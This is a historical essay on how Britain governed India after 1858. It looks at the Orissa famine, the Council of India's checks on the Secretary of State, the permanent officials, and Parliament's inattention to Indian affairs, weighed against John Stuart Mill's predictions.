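Cranborne did act, sending a despatch to India about the famine, according to Hansard's *Motion for an Address*, the record of the 1867 debate. In that debate the MP Patrick Smollett, relying on newspaper reports, described an exchange of telegrams that autumn. The Viceroy, Sir John Lawrence, had asked for a charitable appeal in the City of London. Cranborne refused and told him to use the Indian revenue, which came to £47 million a year. Smollett called this an excellent reply that had come too late.

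Sir James Fergusson, who had been Cranborne's junior minister, denied that Lawrence had needed prompting. He said Lawrence had repeatedly offered Beadon whatever money he needed, and had written home about the famine before Cranborne's despatch could reach him. Cranborne also ordered an inquiry, and Lawrence appointed the commission on 8 December, as Hansard records. The commission's report reached London at the end of May 1867. By then Cranborne had resigned over a bill to give more people in Britain the vote.

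The most serious charge against London is that it had earlier approved the Board of Revenue's policy of leaving the grain trade alone. Henry Seymour made this charge when he opened the debate, and none of the ministers who spoke after him answered it. If Seymour was right, the approval probably came under Wood or de Grey. Wood, the most experienced of London's ministers, was still in office when the Board turned down Ravenshaw's request, so London may have made its worst mistake under him.

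In his speech, Cranborne put nearly all the blame on Bengal. He said officials there had treated political economy as a "fetish", and that Beadon should have bought rice as soon as famine was likely, without waiting for proof. He did not mention his own assurance to the House a year earlier. He did accept some blame on behalf of Parliament, saying that many British officials cared less about Indian lives than about British ones, and that MPs had to set a better example before they could call themselves blameless.

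Mill heard all this as MP for Westminster. Seymour pointed out that Mill's principles required a government to step in when merchants would not, and Mill called out "Hear, hear". Cranborne later told the House that officials in Bengal had misused Mill's authority as an economist to justify letting people starve. After Cranborne sat down, Mill crossed the floor to congratulate him.

### Who was at fault?

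Most of the blame belongs to the officials in Bengal. They had the warnings, the money and the authority to buy rice while ships could still land it. A letter to London took weeks, so no government there could have corrected them in time without giving different orders in advance. But a better-informed minister could have demanded larger shipments in July, and would not have told Parliament that the relief was adequate.

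This is awkward for Mill, because the officials who failed were the kind of men he trusted. Beadon returned in 1867, thirty-three years after leaving for India, and Mill wanted to reserve every senior post except the Viceroy's for men with such careers. The Spectator noted in November 1866 that Lord Napier, the Governor of Madras, had done better than Bengal's experienced Lieutenant-Governor, though Indian officials would have called Napier an "ignorant English Peer". The comparison is not entirely fair, since the paper also thought the famine far less severe in Madras. Seymour counted 56,000 deaths there and said that the Madras government had also acted late.

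The Governor-General's council, which Mill had wanted London to copy, did no better. Lawrence was inclined to import rice early in 1866 but gave way to Beadon and his own councillors. Cranborne told the House that several hundred thousand of the dead would have lived if Lawrence had had no council. He called councils and boards "trammels and screens to the incompetent", turning Mill's own image of a screen against him. Northcote replied that Lawrence could not supervise all of India alone and had to rely on others for information. Both were partly right, since Lawrence could have overruled his council, but only by rejecting the word of the man responsible for Orissa. The disaster did not change Mill's mind. The Freemasons' Monthly Magazine's *The Week* reports that later that month he again argued for governing India through a council, while Cranborne wanted the minister to be personally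 responsible.

Nobody received much punishment. Northcote said he might have recalled Beadon if Beadon had still been in office, but he was already on his way home. Several MPs thought Northcote's written censure too mild. Lord William Hay complained that it spread the blame over so many people that no one felt disgraced.

The famine therefore gives Mill's forecast only limited support. Cranborne was ignorant of the situation, misled Parliament and left before the report arrived. But he did not overrule advisers who knew better. Senior officials in Calcutta overruled the people who knew best, local officials such as Barlow.

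### The permanent officials

Ministers relied heavily on civil servants who stayed on when ministers left. The most senior was the Permanent Under-Secretary, who managed the India Office and advised the Secretary of State on Indian administration. O'Brien (2026), in *New cataloguing of Private Office Papers*, names six men who held this post between 1860 and 1924, for an average of more than ten years each. The Secretary of State changed more than twenty times in the same period. Memoranda by Herman Merivale, Permanent Under-Secretary from 1860 to 1874, cover subjects as varied as army prize money, the title of an Indian prince and the consolidation of Acts of Parliament.

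Sir Arthur Godley stayed longest, from 1883 to 1909. Kaminsky, in *India Office and India Office Library*, says Godley served ten Secretaries of State, but the dates show nine terms held by seven men. He had been private secretary to the Liberal leader William Gladstone, and he advised ministers of both parties. Before he took over, critics had joked that the office's clerks, like the fountains in Trafalgar Square, played from ten until four. Godley set precise rules for moving papers through the building and settled which work belonged to the permanent staff and which to the Council's committees. From the 1880s, according to Kaminsky, the staff handled well over 100,000 documents a year.

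A new minister could therefore ask Godley what the office had decided before and how to get something done. Godley's knowledge of India came from the correspondence and from colleagues who had worked there, including the members of the Council. Two of his successors, Sir Thomas Holderness and Sir William Duke, had made their careers in the Indian Civil Service, so between 1912 and 1924 the minister's chief adviser had the experience that Mill valued.

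### Private letters and telegrams

Secretaries of State and Viceroys also wrote to each other privately, outside official despatches. A minister could ask frank questions in these letters, and a Viceroy could test an idea before proposing it formally. But the minister heard only the Viceroy's view, and the Viceroy might be badly informed himself. If Lawrence had written to Wood privately in February 1866, he could have passed on his own worries about Orissa, but also Beadon's assurance that all was well. Private letters were also harder for others to check. O'Brien describes a collection of papers that ministers' private secretaries kept outside the office's registers.

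The telegraph made consultation much faster. Kaminsky dates its arrival in India to 1870, when a more reliable undersea cable opened, but the exchange between Cranborne and Lawrence shows that London was already using telegrams in 1866. Speed alone did not help Orissa, since Ravenshaw's request for rice and the Board's refusal had both gone by telegraph.

Cranborne, by now Lord Salisbury, returned to the India Office in February 1874, as another famine threatened northern Bengal. A month later, according to Hansard, he told the Lords that figures sent by telegraph were among the most unsatisfactory things to deal with. He could not tell whether 420,000 tons was all the rice the Viceroy had bought, and wanted to see a written despatch before speaking with confidence. Other messages were more useful, including one that had just warned him that the relief work would be in danger unless Britain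 sent more engine-drivers.

Salisbury had learned from Orissa. He told the Lords that officials there had failed to see that ordinary routine could not prevent an extraordinary calamity, and he promised an ample margin of supplies this time. Very few people died. Most of the credit belongs to the Viceroy, Lord Northbrook, whose preparations had begun before Salisbury took office. But four to five million people died in the Madras famine of 1876 to 1878, after the next Viceroy, Lord Lytton, took what the BBC calls a hands-off approach. Salisbury was Secretary of State until April 1878, but the telegraph, his years in the post and his memory of Orissa were not enough to prevent those deaths.

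Mill would not have accepted the permanent officials as an answer to his forecast, because he objected to government by men whose names the public did not know and whom Parliament could not hold to account. The same objection applies to his own anonymous drafting for the Company, though he could reply that his drafts had gone to directors who did not work for the minister. Godley's staff gave the minister they worked for much of the continuity and some of the knowledge that Mill had expected him to lack, but they had no independent power to stop him.

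## Was the Council of India a check on the minister?

Unlike the permanent officials, the Council of India could stop the minister on some questions, but Mill had warned that it might only be a screen. The Spectator reported in July 1858 that Lord Broughton, a former President of the Board of Control, expected the proposed Council to cause so much strife that a Secretary of State would govern better alone. The MP John Roebuck predicted that year that the minister would be the sole governing power within a few years. Lord Crewe, then Secretary of State himself, recalled Roebuck's forecast in a speech of 31 July 1913, printed in Hansard's *The India Office*. Roebuck was closer to the truth than Broughton, though what he predicted took about fifty years.

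### What the Act gave the Council

The Act of 1858 protected the Council's fifteen members from the minister. They held office during good behaviour, and the Crown could remove one only if both Houses of Parliament asked it to. Each received £1,200 a year from Indian revenue. The Crown chose successors to the eight members it had appointed, but the Council itself elected successors to the seven whom the directors had picked. At least nine members needed the ten years' experience of India and had to have left India no more than ten years before joining, unless they had been directors or had worked in the Company's London office.

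The minister had the stronger position in Council meetings. He presided, voted, called the meetings and decided how the Council did its work. Five members made a quorum. If he was present and the members disagreed with him, his decision was normally final. Almost every decision they made without him needed his written approval before it took effect.

The minister needed a majority vote of the Council to spend Indian revenue, borrow, buy or sell property, appoint most members of the Viceroy's and governors' councils, make rules on who controlled appointments in India, or reinstate officials whom an authority there had suspended or removed. These requirements protected the revenue and the careers of officials. The Council had a binding vote on law, land tax or schooling only where a measure cost money.

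Parliament also made the minister's duty to give reasons narrower than Mill had wanted, limiting it to drafts that the minister left in the Council room. At a meeting, he could overrule everyone present without having to explain why, although any member could insist on having his own opinion recorded in the minutes.

| What Mill asked for | What Parliament enacted | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the minister to choose most members | The directors, and later the Council, chose seven of fifteen | Nearly |
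| About eighteen members | Fifteen | Mostly |
| Two-thirds with experience of India | Nine of fifteen | Nearly |
| Regular meetings | At least one a week | Yes |
| All ordinary business done in Council | The minister could leave drafts in the room for seven days instead | No |
| The Council to write despatches and the minister to revise them | The minister decided who wrote them | No |
| Control of the office staff | The minister appointed them in Council, but his decision was final | No |
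| Written reasons for overruling the Council | Required only after a majority had written against a draft | Partly |
| A veto on spending | A majority vote | Yes, on paper |
| A say in secret business | None, unless the order needed a majority vote | No |

Mill got most of what he wanted on the Council's membership but little on procedure, which he had called the real constitution of India.

The Council's check on the minister was weakest on secret business. He could send secret orders without telling the Council, and he could withhold from it any letter from India that would once have gone to the Secret Committee. Kaminsky, in *British India Office, The*, writes that the President of the Board of Control had lacked the power to overrule his advisers on urgent and secret matters. This cannot be right about secret matters, because Presidents had used the Secret Committee to overrule their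 advisers, and Mill had complained about it.

### The veto on spending

Almost every policy costs money, so a council that could refuse funds might have controlled nearly everything. Lord Salisbury, who had headed the India Office as Lord Cranborne until 1867, thought his Council had tried to do so. He complained in the House of Lords on 11 March 1869 that members used their vote on money to interfere in every other kind of measure. He accepted the veto as a protection in commercial matters, such as guarantees to railway companies, but otherwise thought the Council an "incubus on the minister".

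The Duke of Argyll, by then Secretary of State, replied that the minister was "absolutely supreme" in finance as in everything else. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which forbade any grant of Indian revenue without a majority vote. The Labour politician Ramsay MacDonald writes in *The Government of India* that the lawyers in the Lords contradicted one another hopelessly.

Politics settled the question more than law did. When the economist and MP Henry Fawcett raised it again in 1880, the prevailing view was that the Council could restrain ordinary spending but could not defeat a cabinet policy by refusing to pay for it. Sir Henry Maine, a jurist who sat on the Council, warned that if members tried this, both parties would unite to abolish the Council.

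Crewe took much the same view in 1913. According to Hansard, he admitted that the Council could in theory make government almost impossible, but said that experienced men who wanted to agree would always find a way to do so. In 1917, however, Edwin Montagu, a former junior minister at the India Office, told the Commons of an actual case that had been "a very near thing", in which the Council might have tied India to a policy that the cabinet and the Commons opposed.

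Mill's veto was therefore useful against waste and expensive requests from outsiders, but much weaker against a government that had made up its mind. Sir Charles Wood, the minister with the longest experience of the early Council, told the Lords that a firm and honest minister would never have the slightest difficulty with his Council, and later that a strong Council helped him to resist party pressure. But a minister might welcome such help and still resent any attempt by the Council to restrain him.

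### Ministers choose the members

Parliament changed the rules for membership of the Council in 1869. Argyll proposed terms of ten years, which the government could extend to fifteen, in place of tenure during good behaviour. He argued that the railways were changing India so quickly that he needed advisers who had been there recently. Salisbury then carried an amendment that ended the Council's power to elect members, so that the Crown filled every vacancy. The Council had used this power to offer Mill a seat after he had already been offered one before. Parliament also took away the Council's vote on appointments to the councils of the Viceroy and the governors.

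Mill's theory implies that the Council would weaken once ministers chose all its members. It did weaken, but slowly. Lord Randolph Churchill, who was Secretary of State in 1885, called it "an invaluable instrument". Lord George Hamilton, who held the office from 1895 to 1903, said it was really a cabinet, with absolute control over Indian spending, and thought it a better check on expenditure than the Treasury. By Hamilton's time ministers must have chosen nearly all the members.

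Both men had an interest in saying that they had listened to expert advice. Sir Alfred Lyall, who had governed a large province before serving on the Council for fifteen years from 1888, was less impressed. He compared the members to "old hulks laid up in dock" and expected to distrust his own judgment after a year or two in London. He was Hamilton's closest adviser, but even he wrote that a member could "prevent some mischief but do little good".

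Parliament made two smaller changes. From 1876 the minister could appoint up to three legal or financial experts on the old secure tenure, and from 1889 he could leave places empty until only ten members remained, which saved money.

The Council's influence fell most sharply after 1905, under John Morley. By then ministers had been choosing every new member for more than thirty-five years, so the method of appointment cannot fully explain the decline. Fixed terms may have made members more cautious, but how business reached them seems to have mattered more, as Mill would have expected from his other argument.

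### What the committees did

Mill had feared that members would see only finished despatches and soon stop objecting. For several decades the committees partly prevented this. According to Hansard, Crewe explained in 1913 that a draft was likely to get through a full meeting faster if three or four members had already agreed on it. A draft left in the Council room for seven days was also less likely to provoke a late objection if a committee had examined it first. Officials had therefore come to send nearly everything to a committee, however trivial.

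By 1913 the Council had seven committees. Crewe quoted a predecessor who had found the office's procedure "intolerably cumbrous and dilatory", and he complained that files were passed back and forth and got longer each time. Much of the business then went from the committees to the full Council in what he called a perfunctory way.

The slowness let members object before a minister had publicly committed himself, although from 1859 the department heads generally wrote the first drafts. Crewe said that ministers overrode the Council only "on the very rarest occasions", and Kaminsky agrees that they rarely used this power. This could mean that ministers gave way early, that members did, or that the two sides agreed from the start. Mill's figure for how seldom the Board of Control altered Company drafts is ambiguous in the same way.

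The surviving records support Crewe up to a point. The British Library's *Council of India*, a catalogue of the Council's archive, lists 122 volumes of minutes, five volumes of members' dissents and three more of original dissents. The dissents run from 1858 to 1935, so members kept objecting. Minutes on orders sent under the urgency clause fill only two volumes. Counting volumes is a crude measure, and we can learn nothing from it about secret orders, for which the minister had to give neither reasons nor notice.

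### When the Council resisted

In the Council of India's first two years, a dissent by a minority of its members may have helped to change a decision. Lord Canning, the Viceroy, disliked having to discuss business with his executive council in Calcutta and wanted to rule through secretaries whom he could appoint and consult as he pleased. Stanley was inclined to agree. In May 1859 a committee of the Council of India approved the idea by a considerable majority, and most of a second committee also approved it after Wood took office.

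H. T. Prinsep, one of the dissenters, wrote that the plan went far towards "unmitigated bureaucratic despotism" and that someone above the Viceroy should always choose his advisers. The committees' reports then went to India, where Sir Bartle Frere of the Viceroy's council argued that Viceroys needed more responsible advisers, not fewer. Canning's views also changed, and when Parliament reformed the Indian councils in 1861, it kept the Viceroy's council. Prinsep's dissent can explain only part of that outcome. The case is awkward for Mill's argument because most of the London experts who considered the matter had voted to replace the body he wanted London to copy.

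Members were less successful against Cranborne in 1866 or 1867. Argyll later told the Lords that Cranborne had accepted a project put forward by some commercial bodies, and that the Council had opposed it with the support of the Government of India. Mill had hoped an expert body would do just this when private interests influenced the minister, but the Council eventually gave way.

Montagu's near defeat is the best sign that a Council majority could frighten a government. On this evidence, the Council succeeded mainly on ordinary spending and in arguments that members won before anyone had to vote.

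### How ministers got round it

When Salisbury returned to the India Office in 1874, he relied much less on the Council and wanted to settle policy by private letters with the Viceroy. Council members who shared the views of Lord Lawrence, the former Viceroy, strongly opposed Salisbury's policy on the north-west frontier, including the occupation of Quetta, but he had the cabinet's support and went ahead. In 1894 all the Council's members protested against a concession on cotton duties, again without success.

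A minister could also fail to act. While Lord Hartington was Secretary of State, the Council asked him to send the Viceroy, Lord Ripon, a secret memorandum in which Maine warned about what became the Ilbert bill, a proposal to let some Indian judges try Europeans in country districts. Hartington never sent it. His successor, Lord Kimberley, told the members that they should have conveyed the warning formally. He had a point, since they had relied on Hartington's goodwill when they could have used the official procedure.

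The decision to move India's capital from Calcutta to Delhi is a more serious example. George V announced it in India in December 1911, together with the reversal of a hated partition of Bengal. The Viceroy's government had proposed both, and Crewe and the cabinet had accepted them. The Council of India also agreed, but it can hardly have had time to consider the heavy cost, even though its vote on spending was supposed to be its strongest power. Refusing would have meant opposing the Viceroy, the minister and the cabinet together.

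During the First World War, private telegrams kept the Council from following the Government of India's campaign against the Turks in Mesopotamia, which led to the surrender of a besieged force at Kut in 1916. A commission of inquiry found that such telegrams between the minister and the Viceroy had become almost the regular channel for official business, and that neither the Council of India nor the Viceroy's own council had been able to follow events. Austen Chamberlain, the Secretary of State, replied that he could lawfully have marked the same telegrams secret, and the commission would then have had no complaint about them. He was right about the law. Half a century after Mill had asked for a say in secret business, the minister could still use the exception for such business to withhold telegrams about a war from the Council meant to advise him.

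### Morley and the first Indian members

In 1907 Morley obtained an Act that set the Council's size at between ten and fourteen members, shortened their terms to seven years and cut their salaries to £1,000. New members could not have been away from India for more than five years. Morley wanted the larger Council so that he could appoint two Indians, which he did that year. They joined before the Indian Councils Act of 1909, although Kaminsky connects their arrival with that Act. Parliament did not require Indian members, so later ministers could have stopped appointing them.

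Morley consulted the Council very little. J. H. Morgan, who wrote an appreciation of him, thought that no Secretary of State had consulted it less or admonished a Viceroy more. Morley considered some of its members reactionary and turned to outsiders who held no official position. He took his private telegrams with him when he left, so his successors could not consult them at the office.

Morley still thought the Council could cause him trouble. MacDonald cites a letter in which he told the Viceroy, Lord Minto, that their plan to reform Indian government might go wrong in the cabinet, in his Council or in the Commons. Though a masterful minister, he preferred to have the Council's consent, and he was later relieved that he had not needed to overrule it.

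One reason appears in Morley's attempt to recruit Lord Cromer, who had recently retired after governing Egypt for many years. Cromer agreed in August 1907, but he was a peer, and the Act of 1858 barred anyone who could sit in Parliament from joining the Council. Morley wrote to Minto that Cromer would have given the Council "a strength and authority in the public eye" that they would need in troubled times. Morley may also have wanted Cromer's advice, but seeking a member for his public authority is close to what Mill meant by a screen.

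MacDonald wrote that once the minister and the Viceroy had agreed on a policy, MPs generally accepted it because they assumed that the expert councils knew best. He also thought that a Secretary of State who answered to both Parliament and the Council could use one to protect himself from the other. Mill had predicted this in 1858, though he expected a powerless Council to be the cause, while MacDonald thought the Council had too much power.

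### Curzon's defence and the end of the Council

Crewe did not want to abolish the Council. In his 1913 speech he said that having to argue with it made him state his own case more accurately. He also valued its help against the Government of India. He said a new minister facing a headstrong Viceroy backed by experienced local officials would need to be a Bismarck to hold his own. On this account, the Council was most useful in giving the minister enough expertise to check the Government of India.

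In 1914 he introduced a bill to speed up the office. It would have made committees the exception, attached members to particular departments and lengthened the list of secret subjects the minister could handle alone. It would also have required him to appoint two Indians from a list drawn up by the non-official members of India's legislative councils.

Lord Curzon, Viceroy from 1899 to 1905, led the attack on the bill, arguing that it would remove a vast range of business from the Council's view and leave "an impotent and costly sham". Kaminsky writes that Curzon saw the Council as protection against attempts by the India Office to browbeat the Government of India, though as Viceroy he had accused its members of wanting to thwart him. According to The Spectator (1914), Morley turned the charge of seeking arbitrary power back on Curzon. Curzon answered that he had never overruled his own council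 in India, while Morley had been one of the greatest despots the India Office had known, though the most enlightened.

Other peers objected to letting elected politicians draw up the list. Lord Sydenham said that India's princes did not believe in elections, according to The Spectator. The main objection was the autocratic power the bill would give the Secretary of State, according to a cable in the Oamaru Mail, *Council of India Bill* (1914). Crewe replied that countless checks on the minister would remain, The Spectator reported. The government had told the Viceroy and the Council about the bill beforehand, but a junior minister admitted in Parliament that it had not submitted the text to the Government of India for approval (Hansard, 1914). The Lords rejected the bill by 96 votes to 38.

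Curzon's two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if Morley had been a despot under the existing rules, the Council Curzon was defending had not stopped him. The Council could still delay a minister and make him hear objections, and Curzon had good reason to fear losing that. But the bill's defeat did not restore the influence the Council had already lost.

The Government of India Act of 1919 weakened the Council further. According to Kaminsky, it became purely consultative and met monthly instead of weekly, though the number of Indian members rose to three. The Government of India Act of 1935 replaced it in 1937 with a group of Advisers, whom the Secretary of State consulted only if he wished. The Advisers' minutes for the ten years to 1947 fill two volumes in the British Library, compared with the fifteen or so they would have filled at the Council's average rate.

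### Whose interests did the members defend?

The Indian National Congress, founded in 1885 to press for political reform, wanted to abolish the Council. MacDonald records that the second resolution of its first meeting called abolition "the necessary preliminary to all other reforms". The delegates also asked for larger legislative councils, civil service examinations in India as well as England, and lower military spending. They evidently expected the Council to obstruct such changes. Its members at the time were British, and most had spent their careers in the service that the Congress wanted to open to Indians.

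Mill had paid little attention to this problem. He thought that an expert body would have no one to serve but the governed, and he regarded a career in India as a qualification. But retired officials still had ties to the service. Under the Act of 1858, each Council member had one of every seventeen nominations for most army cadetships, and the minister had two. Parliament also reserved at least a tenth of these cadetships for the sons of men who had served in India. Council members were therefore advising on the size and cost of an army to which they could nominate cadets.

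MacDonald argued that the Council resembled a group of unaccountable civil servants who could hamper a minister trying to do what he thought right. The request that Hartington ignored fits this description, because Maine was warning against a measure that would have given Indian judges more authority. Lyall's remark that members could do little good also fits it. A body that can block changes more easily than it can introduce them will tend to preserve the habits its members grew up with.

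The Council did not always defend the service against Indians, though. The members who protested about cotton duties in 1894 were defending Indian interests, and they warned that the concession would damage Indian confidence in British rule. The Montagu-Chelmsford report proposed the first steps towards responsible self-government, and in 1918 the whole Council supported it as broadly the safest way forward. Montagu, by then Secretary of State, had taken two Council members, one British and one Indian, on his tour of India before the report was written. They joined the discussion while he was still making up his mind, which was when Mill had said advice would count.

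The Congress also seems to have changed its approach. According to Hansard, the MP Sir John Rees asked in the Commons in July 1914 about Congress representatives who had come to London to promote Crewe's bill. If his description was accurate, the Congress now supported a bill that would have kept the Council and given Indian politicians some influence over its membership. Mill had wanted someone other than the minister to choose most of the members, but he had never suggested that Indians should choose them.

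## Did Parliament pay attention to India?

Parliament itself could have made up for a weak Council by watching the minister, but Mill had predicted that it would not. Two years after the transfer, John Bright complained that Parliament "cares about India little more than the Cabinet". *The House of Commons and India 1874–1880* (1982), which quotes him, describes a "habitual neglect" of India. It finds that Indian affairs drew little attention at Westminster until Disraeli's government made them a party issue in the 1870s.

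### The Indian budget debate

MPs could count on one debate about India a year. The law required the Secretary of State to lay the Indian accounts before Parliament. In 1908, according to Hansard, these were the final accounts for the year to March 1907, revised figures for the next year and estimates for the current one. In the debate, the Secretary of State or his deputy reviewed events in India, and MPs replied. MPs could not change the budget, because the Commons neither raised India's taxes nor approved its spending, and the motion at the end was a formality.

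Governments usually left the Indian budget debate until late in the session. It was held on 13 August in 1878, 22 August in 1883 and 14 August in 1894. On 29 July 1889, the radical MP Charles Bradlaugh asked when it would be and whether members could have two days' notice (Hansard). W. H. Smith, the leader of the House, could not give him a date or an absolute promise of notice. In 1893 the House had still not reached the Indian budget by 1 September, when members of both parties were asking for two days to discuss it. One MP warned that people all over India saw the delay as "a settled determination" to treat their affairs as trifles (Hansard).

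An earlier date might not have improved attendance. During the famine of 1897, Samuel Smith, a Liberal MP, asked the government to choose a time that would allow full attendance. The First Lord of the Treasury replied that the House felt great sympathy for India, but that this would not necessarily produce a large audience at any time of year (Hansard).

Sir William Plowden, another Liberal, said in an 1891 speech printed in Hansard that the House had spent a little over seven hours on the accounts in 1888, less than six in 1889, and five hours and nineteen minutes in 1890. The longest debate of the decade, in 1885, took nearly nine hours. In no session in ten years had the House spent fifteen hours on Indian business of all kinds. Sir William Harcourt, a leading Liberal, remarked that the House could spend almost as long on stopping the people of Dublin from moving a pillar.

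Plowden wanted to reverse a change that the House had made almost by accident. Members had been able to raise any Indian subject on the motion that the Speaker leave the chair, which came before the accounts. A standing order of February 1888, meant to stop MPs from debating the principle of a bill twice, removed this opportunity and confined them to finance. Sir Roper Lethbridge, a Conservative, came to the next debate with a pocket full of letters from India, but gave up after the chairman called him to order twice. In 1890 the chairman also stopped Bradlaugh from discussing a syndicate that he thought would push up India's salt tax. Lethbridge said that hardly anyone had understood the effect of the new rule when it passed. The Commons had cut down its main debate on India without noticing, which is better evidence of inattention than any count of the hours it spent on India. By 1894 members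 could again propose general motions before the accounts.

Sir Richard Temple, a former Indian official, defended the House. He said it also held "vivid and forceful" debates on India on other evenings, and that members could question the minister on any day. James Bryce replied that backbenchers could rarely get an evening after the middle of May, and that it was hard to bring back the forty members needed for a sitting at nine at night. He said he had heard no complaint more often on his travels in India than that the House of Commons was indifferent.

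Guldi (2021), in *The Official Mind's View of Empire, in Miniature*, used digitised parliamentary debates to measure which places MPs mentioned, and found a bias towards Europe. Within the empire, MPs favoured territories that Britain had held for a long time. This may have helped India, so its share of the debates was not necessarily small compared with those of other colonies.

### No inquiries and no vote on the minister's pay

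Parliament had held long inquiries before each renewal of the Company's charter, but these lapsed after 1858. Montagu and the Viceroy, Lord Chelmsford, noted this in the Government of India's *Report on Indian Constitutional Reforms* (1918), usually called the Montagu-Chelmsford Report. They wrote that "Parliament ceased to assert control at the very moment when it had acquired it".

The inquiries ended partly because the Company was abolished and partly because Parliament had set no date in 1853 for another review. Ministers could have replaced them but chose not to. MacDonald records that the first resolution of the Indian National Congress, in 1885, asked for a royal commission on how India was governed. In 1908 Morley said he had not entirely banished the idea of reviving the inquiries, but he doubted whether Parliament could still find enough experienced members, and he did not want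 to call officials away from their work in India to give evidence.

Parliament also lacked the usual means of challenging a minister. The Commons voted on most ministers' salaries each year, and a member who disliked a minister's policy could start a debate on it by moving to reduce his pay. But the Secretary of State for India and his office were paid for from Indian revenue, so the Commons had no vote on his salary. Lethbridge pointed out that MPs could discuss the grievances of Mauritius or the Falkland Islands when they voted on the Colonial Secretary's salary, but had no such opportunity to discuss India's.

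Several members tried to change this. In 1905 Cathcart Wason moved that Parliament should revive the periodic inquiries and put the salary on the British Estimates, the list of spending that the Commons voted (Hansard (1905)). The following March the Prime Minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, refused to promise anything about the salary, according to Hansard (1906). Keir Hardie, the Labour leader, forced a vote in July. The Evening Star's *Imperial Parliament* (1906) reported that he lost by 64 votes in a thinly attended House, with the opposition helping the government. The newspaper described his motion as an attempt to reduce Morley's pay, but Hardie was asking the House to take over the salary so that it could make such cuts in future.

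Opponents of having Parliament vote the Secretary of State's salary said it would drag India into party politics. In his reply to Hardie, printed in *Speeches on India Affairs*, Morley said he was glad that India was not then a party question, but admitted that some of the hardest party fights in British history had been about India. Montagu and Chelmsford could not see why a debate on the salary should be any more partisan than the existing debate on the accounts. The Government of India Act of 1919 finally required the salary to be paid from money voted by Parliament.

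These arrangements made it easy for MPs to neglect India but did not force them to. Members could still ask questions, propose resolutions or move a vote of no confidence, and Montagu and Chelmsford thought these methods perfectly effective when the public was interested in a subject. They concluded that Parliament's interest had not been "well-sustained or well-informed". Discussion was often out of date, came from "a little knot of members" and rarely led to a decision. They also blamed the lack of regular reviews, as much as any other single cause, for Britain's failure to work out a policy of steady political reform as Indian nationalism grew.

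Montagu had a motive to criticise the old system, since he was proposing to replace it. But he was also criticising his own office, and Hansard supports him. He and Chelmsford proposed a commission on India's political progress after ten years and every twelve years after that, and a Commons select committee to study Indian affairs each session.

They thought Parliament still had some effect. Even "a sleepy guardian" might wake up, and the Secretary of State supervised the Government of India more strictly because he feared having to answer to Parliament. Ministers also relied on Parliament's authority in disputes with Calcutta. When Lord Northbrook's government claimed independence in financial matters in the 1870s, Disraeli's government answered that Parliament would lose its power too if a minister's control were less than complete. Parliament's responsibility for India therefore strengthened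 the minister's position, whether or not MPs were watching him.

### What officials kept from Parliament

The MPs who did take an interest depended on the India Office for information. An annual report on India's "moral and material progress" came with the accounts, but several critics had attacked its quality. Members had no right to see how the Council reached its decisions. In the 1891 debate the MP Charles Conybeare complained that the India Office did everything "in a hole-and-corner manner".

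Two confidential papers about Indian recruits to the civil service show what information MPs lacked. An Act of 1833 had declared that no Indian should be barred from office because of religion, birth, descent or colour. In 1860 a committee of five members of the Council of India reported that the law was failing in practice because the entrance examination was held only in London. They recommended holding the same examination in India on equal terms. The MP Herbert Paul quoted this report in 1893, believing that Parliament had received it. Another MP, Egerton Allen, corrected him, saying on the authority of the India Office's junior minister that the report was confidential and that nobody had ever officially recorded or discussed it. Hansard prints both speeches.

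The second paper was a minute by Lord Lytton, Viceroy from 1876 to 1880. In 1870 Parliament had allowed the Government of India to appoint Indians to senior posts without the London examination, but officials made no rules for using this power until the end of the decade. Lytton wrote privately that the government had begun looking for ways to evade the Act as soon as it passed. He said Indians expected promotion to the highest posts but would never get it. "We have had to choose between prohibiting them and cheating them," he wrote. He called the London examination and a recent cut in its age limit deliberate subterfuges to make the Act a dead letter.

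A speaker at the first Congress read part of the minute aloud in 1885, and Dadabhai Naoroji read it to the Commons in 1893. So for years MPs could have believed their Act was opening the service to Indians while the Viceroy believed his government was cheating them. Mill had expected indifference to keep Parliament ignorant, but in this case officials had also hidden what it needed to know.

### The members who specialised in India

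A few MPs made India their main subject. Colleagues nicknamed Henry Fawcett, a blind economist, the "Member for Hackney and Hindustan". He had never been to India, but he had many contacts there and regularly gave long, detailed speeches on the Indian budget. When he lost his seat at Brighton in 1874, supporters in India sent £400 towards his election expenses at Hackney, according to *The House of Commons and India 1874–1880*. His new constituents seem to have enjoyed his speeches on India, but Frank Hugh O'Donnell, an Irish nationalist with similar interests, found the subject an embarrassment at elections.

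Fawcett's main achievement was a Commons select committee on Indian finance, which sat from 1871 to 1874. It took evidence from officials and Naoroji, and gave critics of Indian spending a large body of published facts. But the committee lapsed with the Parliament of 1874, and the House did not replace it with a permanent one.

The Commons also contained men with long careers in India. In the 1874 Parliament they included Sir George Campbell, who had governed Bengal, and Samuel Laing, who had been India's finance minister. The rule that kept MPs off the Council, which had worried Mill, probably discouraged expertise on India in the House but did not exclude it.

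Bradlaugh took up Indian affairs in the late 1880s and became the Congress's best-known ally in Parliament. In 1890 he introduced a bill for elected members in India's legislative councils. It did not pass, and he died in January 1891. The government's Act of 1892 enlarged the councils and allowed a limited, indirect form of election, so his pressure may have had some effect.

Paul told the House that Naoroji, elected as a Liberal for Finsbury Central in 1892, was the first Indian to sit in it. Sir William Wedderburn, a retired civil servant from Bombay, joined Naoroji there the next year. A London committee, which the Congress had funded since 1889, helped them and published a weekly journal called *India*.

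In August 1894 Samuel Smith moved for a "full and independent Parliamentary inquiry" into the poverty of the Indian people, their taxes and the whole system of government (Hansard's *House Of Commons*). In 1895 the government set up a royal commission under Lord Welby, a former head of the Treasury, with Naoroji and Wedderburn among its members. Its inquiry was narrower than Smith had wanted, covering only India's expenditure and how Britain and India should share certain costs. The commission recommended putting £50,000 on the British Estimates, a proposal Herbert Roberts was still citing in the 1905 debate on the minister's salary. The specialists could therefore get facts published and small sums discussed, but they could not make the House examine India regularly.

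### The vote of 2 June 1893

Their greatest success came on a Friday night in 1893, when Paul moved that every open examination for the Indian civil services then held only in England should be held in India and England at the same time, with all candidates ranked in a single order of merit. Fawcett had proposed the same thing in 1868. The most important of these examinations was for the covenanted civil service, whose members held the senior administrative posts. According to Hansard, Paul told the House that fewer than twenty of the service's nearly 1,000 members were Indian. An Indian candidate had to spend about £1,000 on travelling to England and living there, with no guarantee of passing. Under Paul's plan, those who passed in India would still train in England for two years.

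Paul's case had unexpected support from Lord Stanley, the first Secretary of State for India. In 1853 Stanley had asked MPs to imagine that the examination was held only in Calcutta, and to consider how many English families would send a son there for two or three years on the chance of a post. Naoroji seconded the motion and said Parliament now had to decide whether it had meant its promises.

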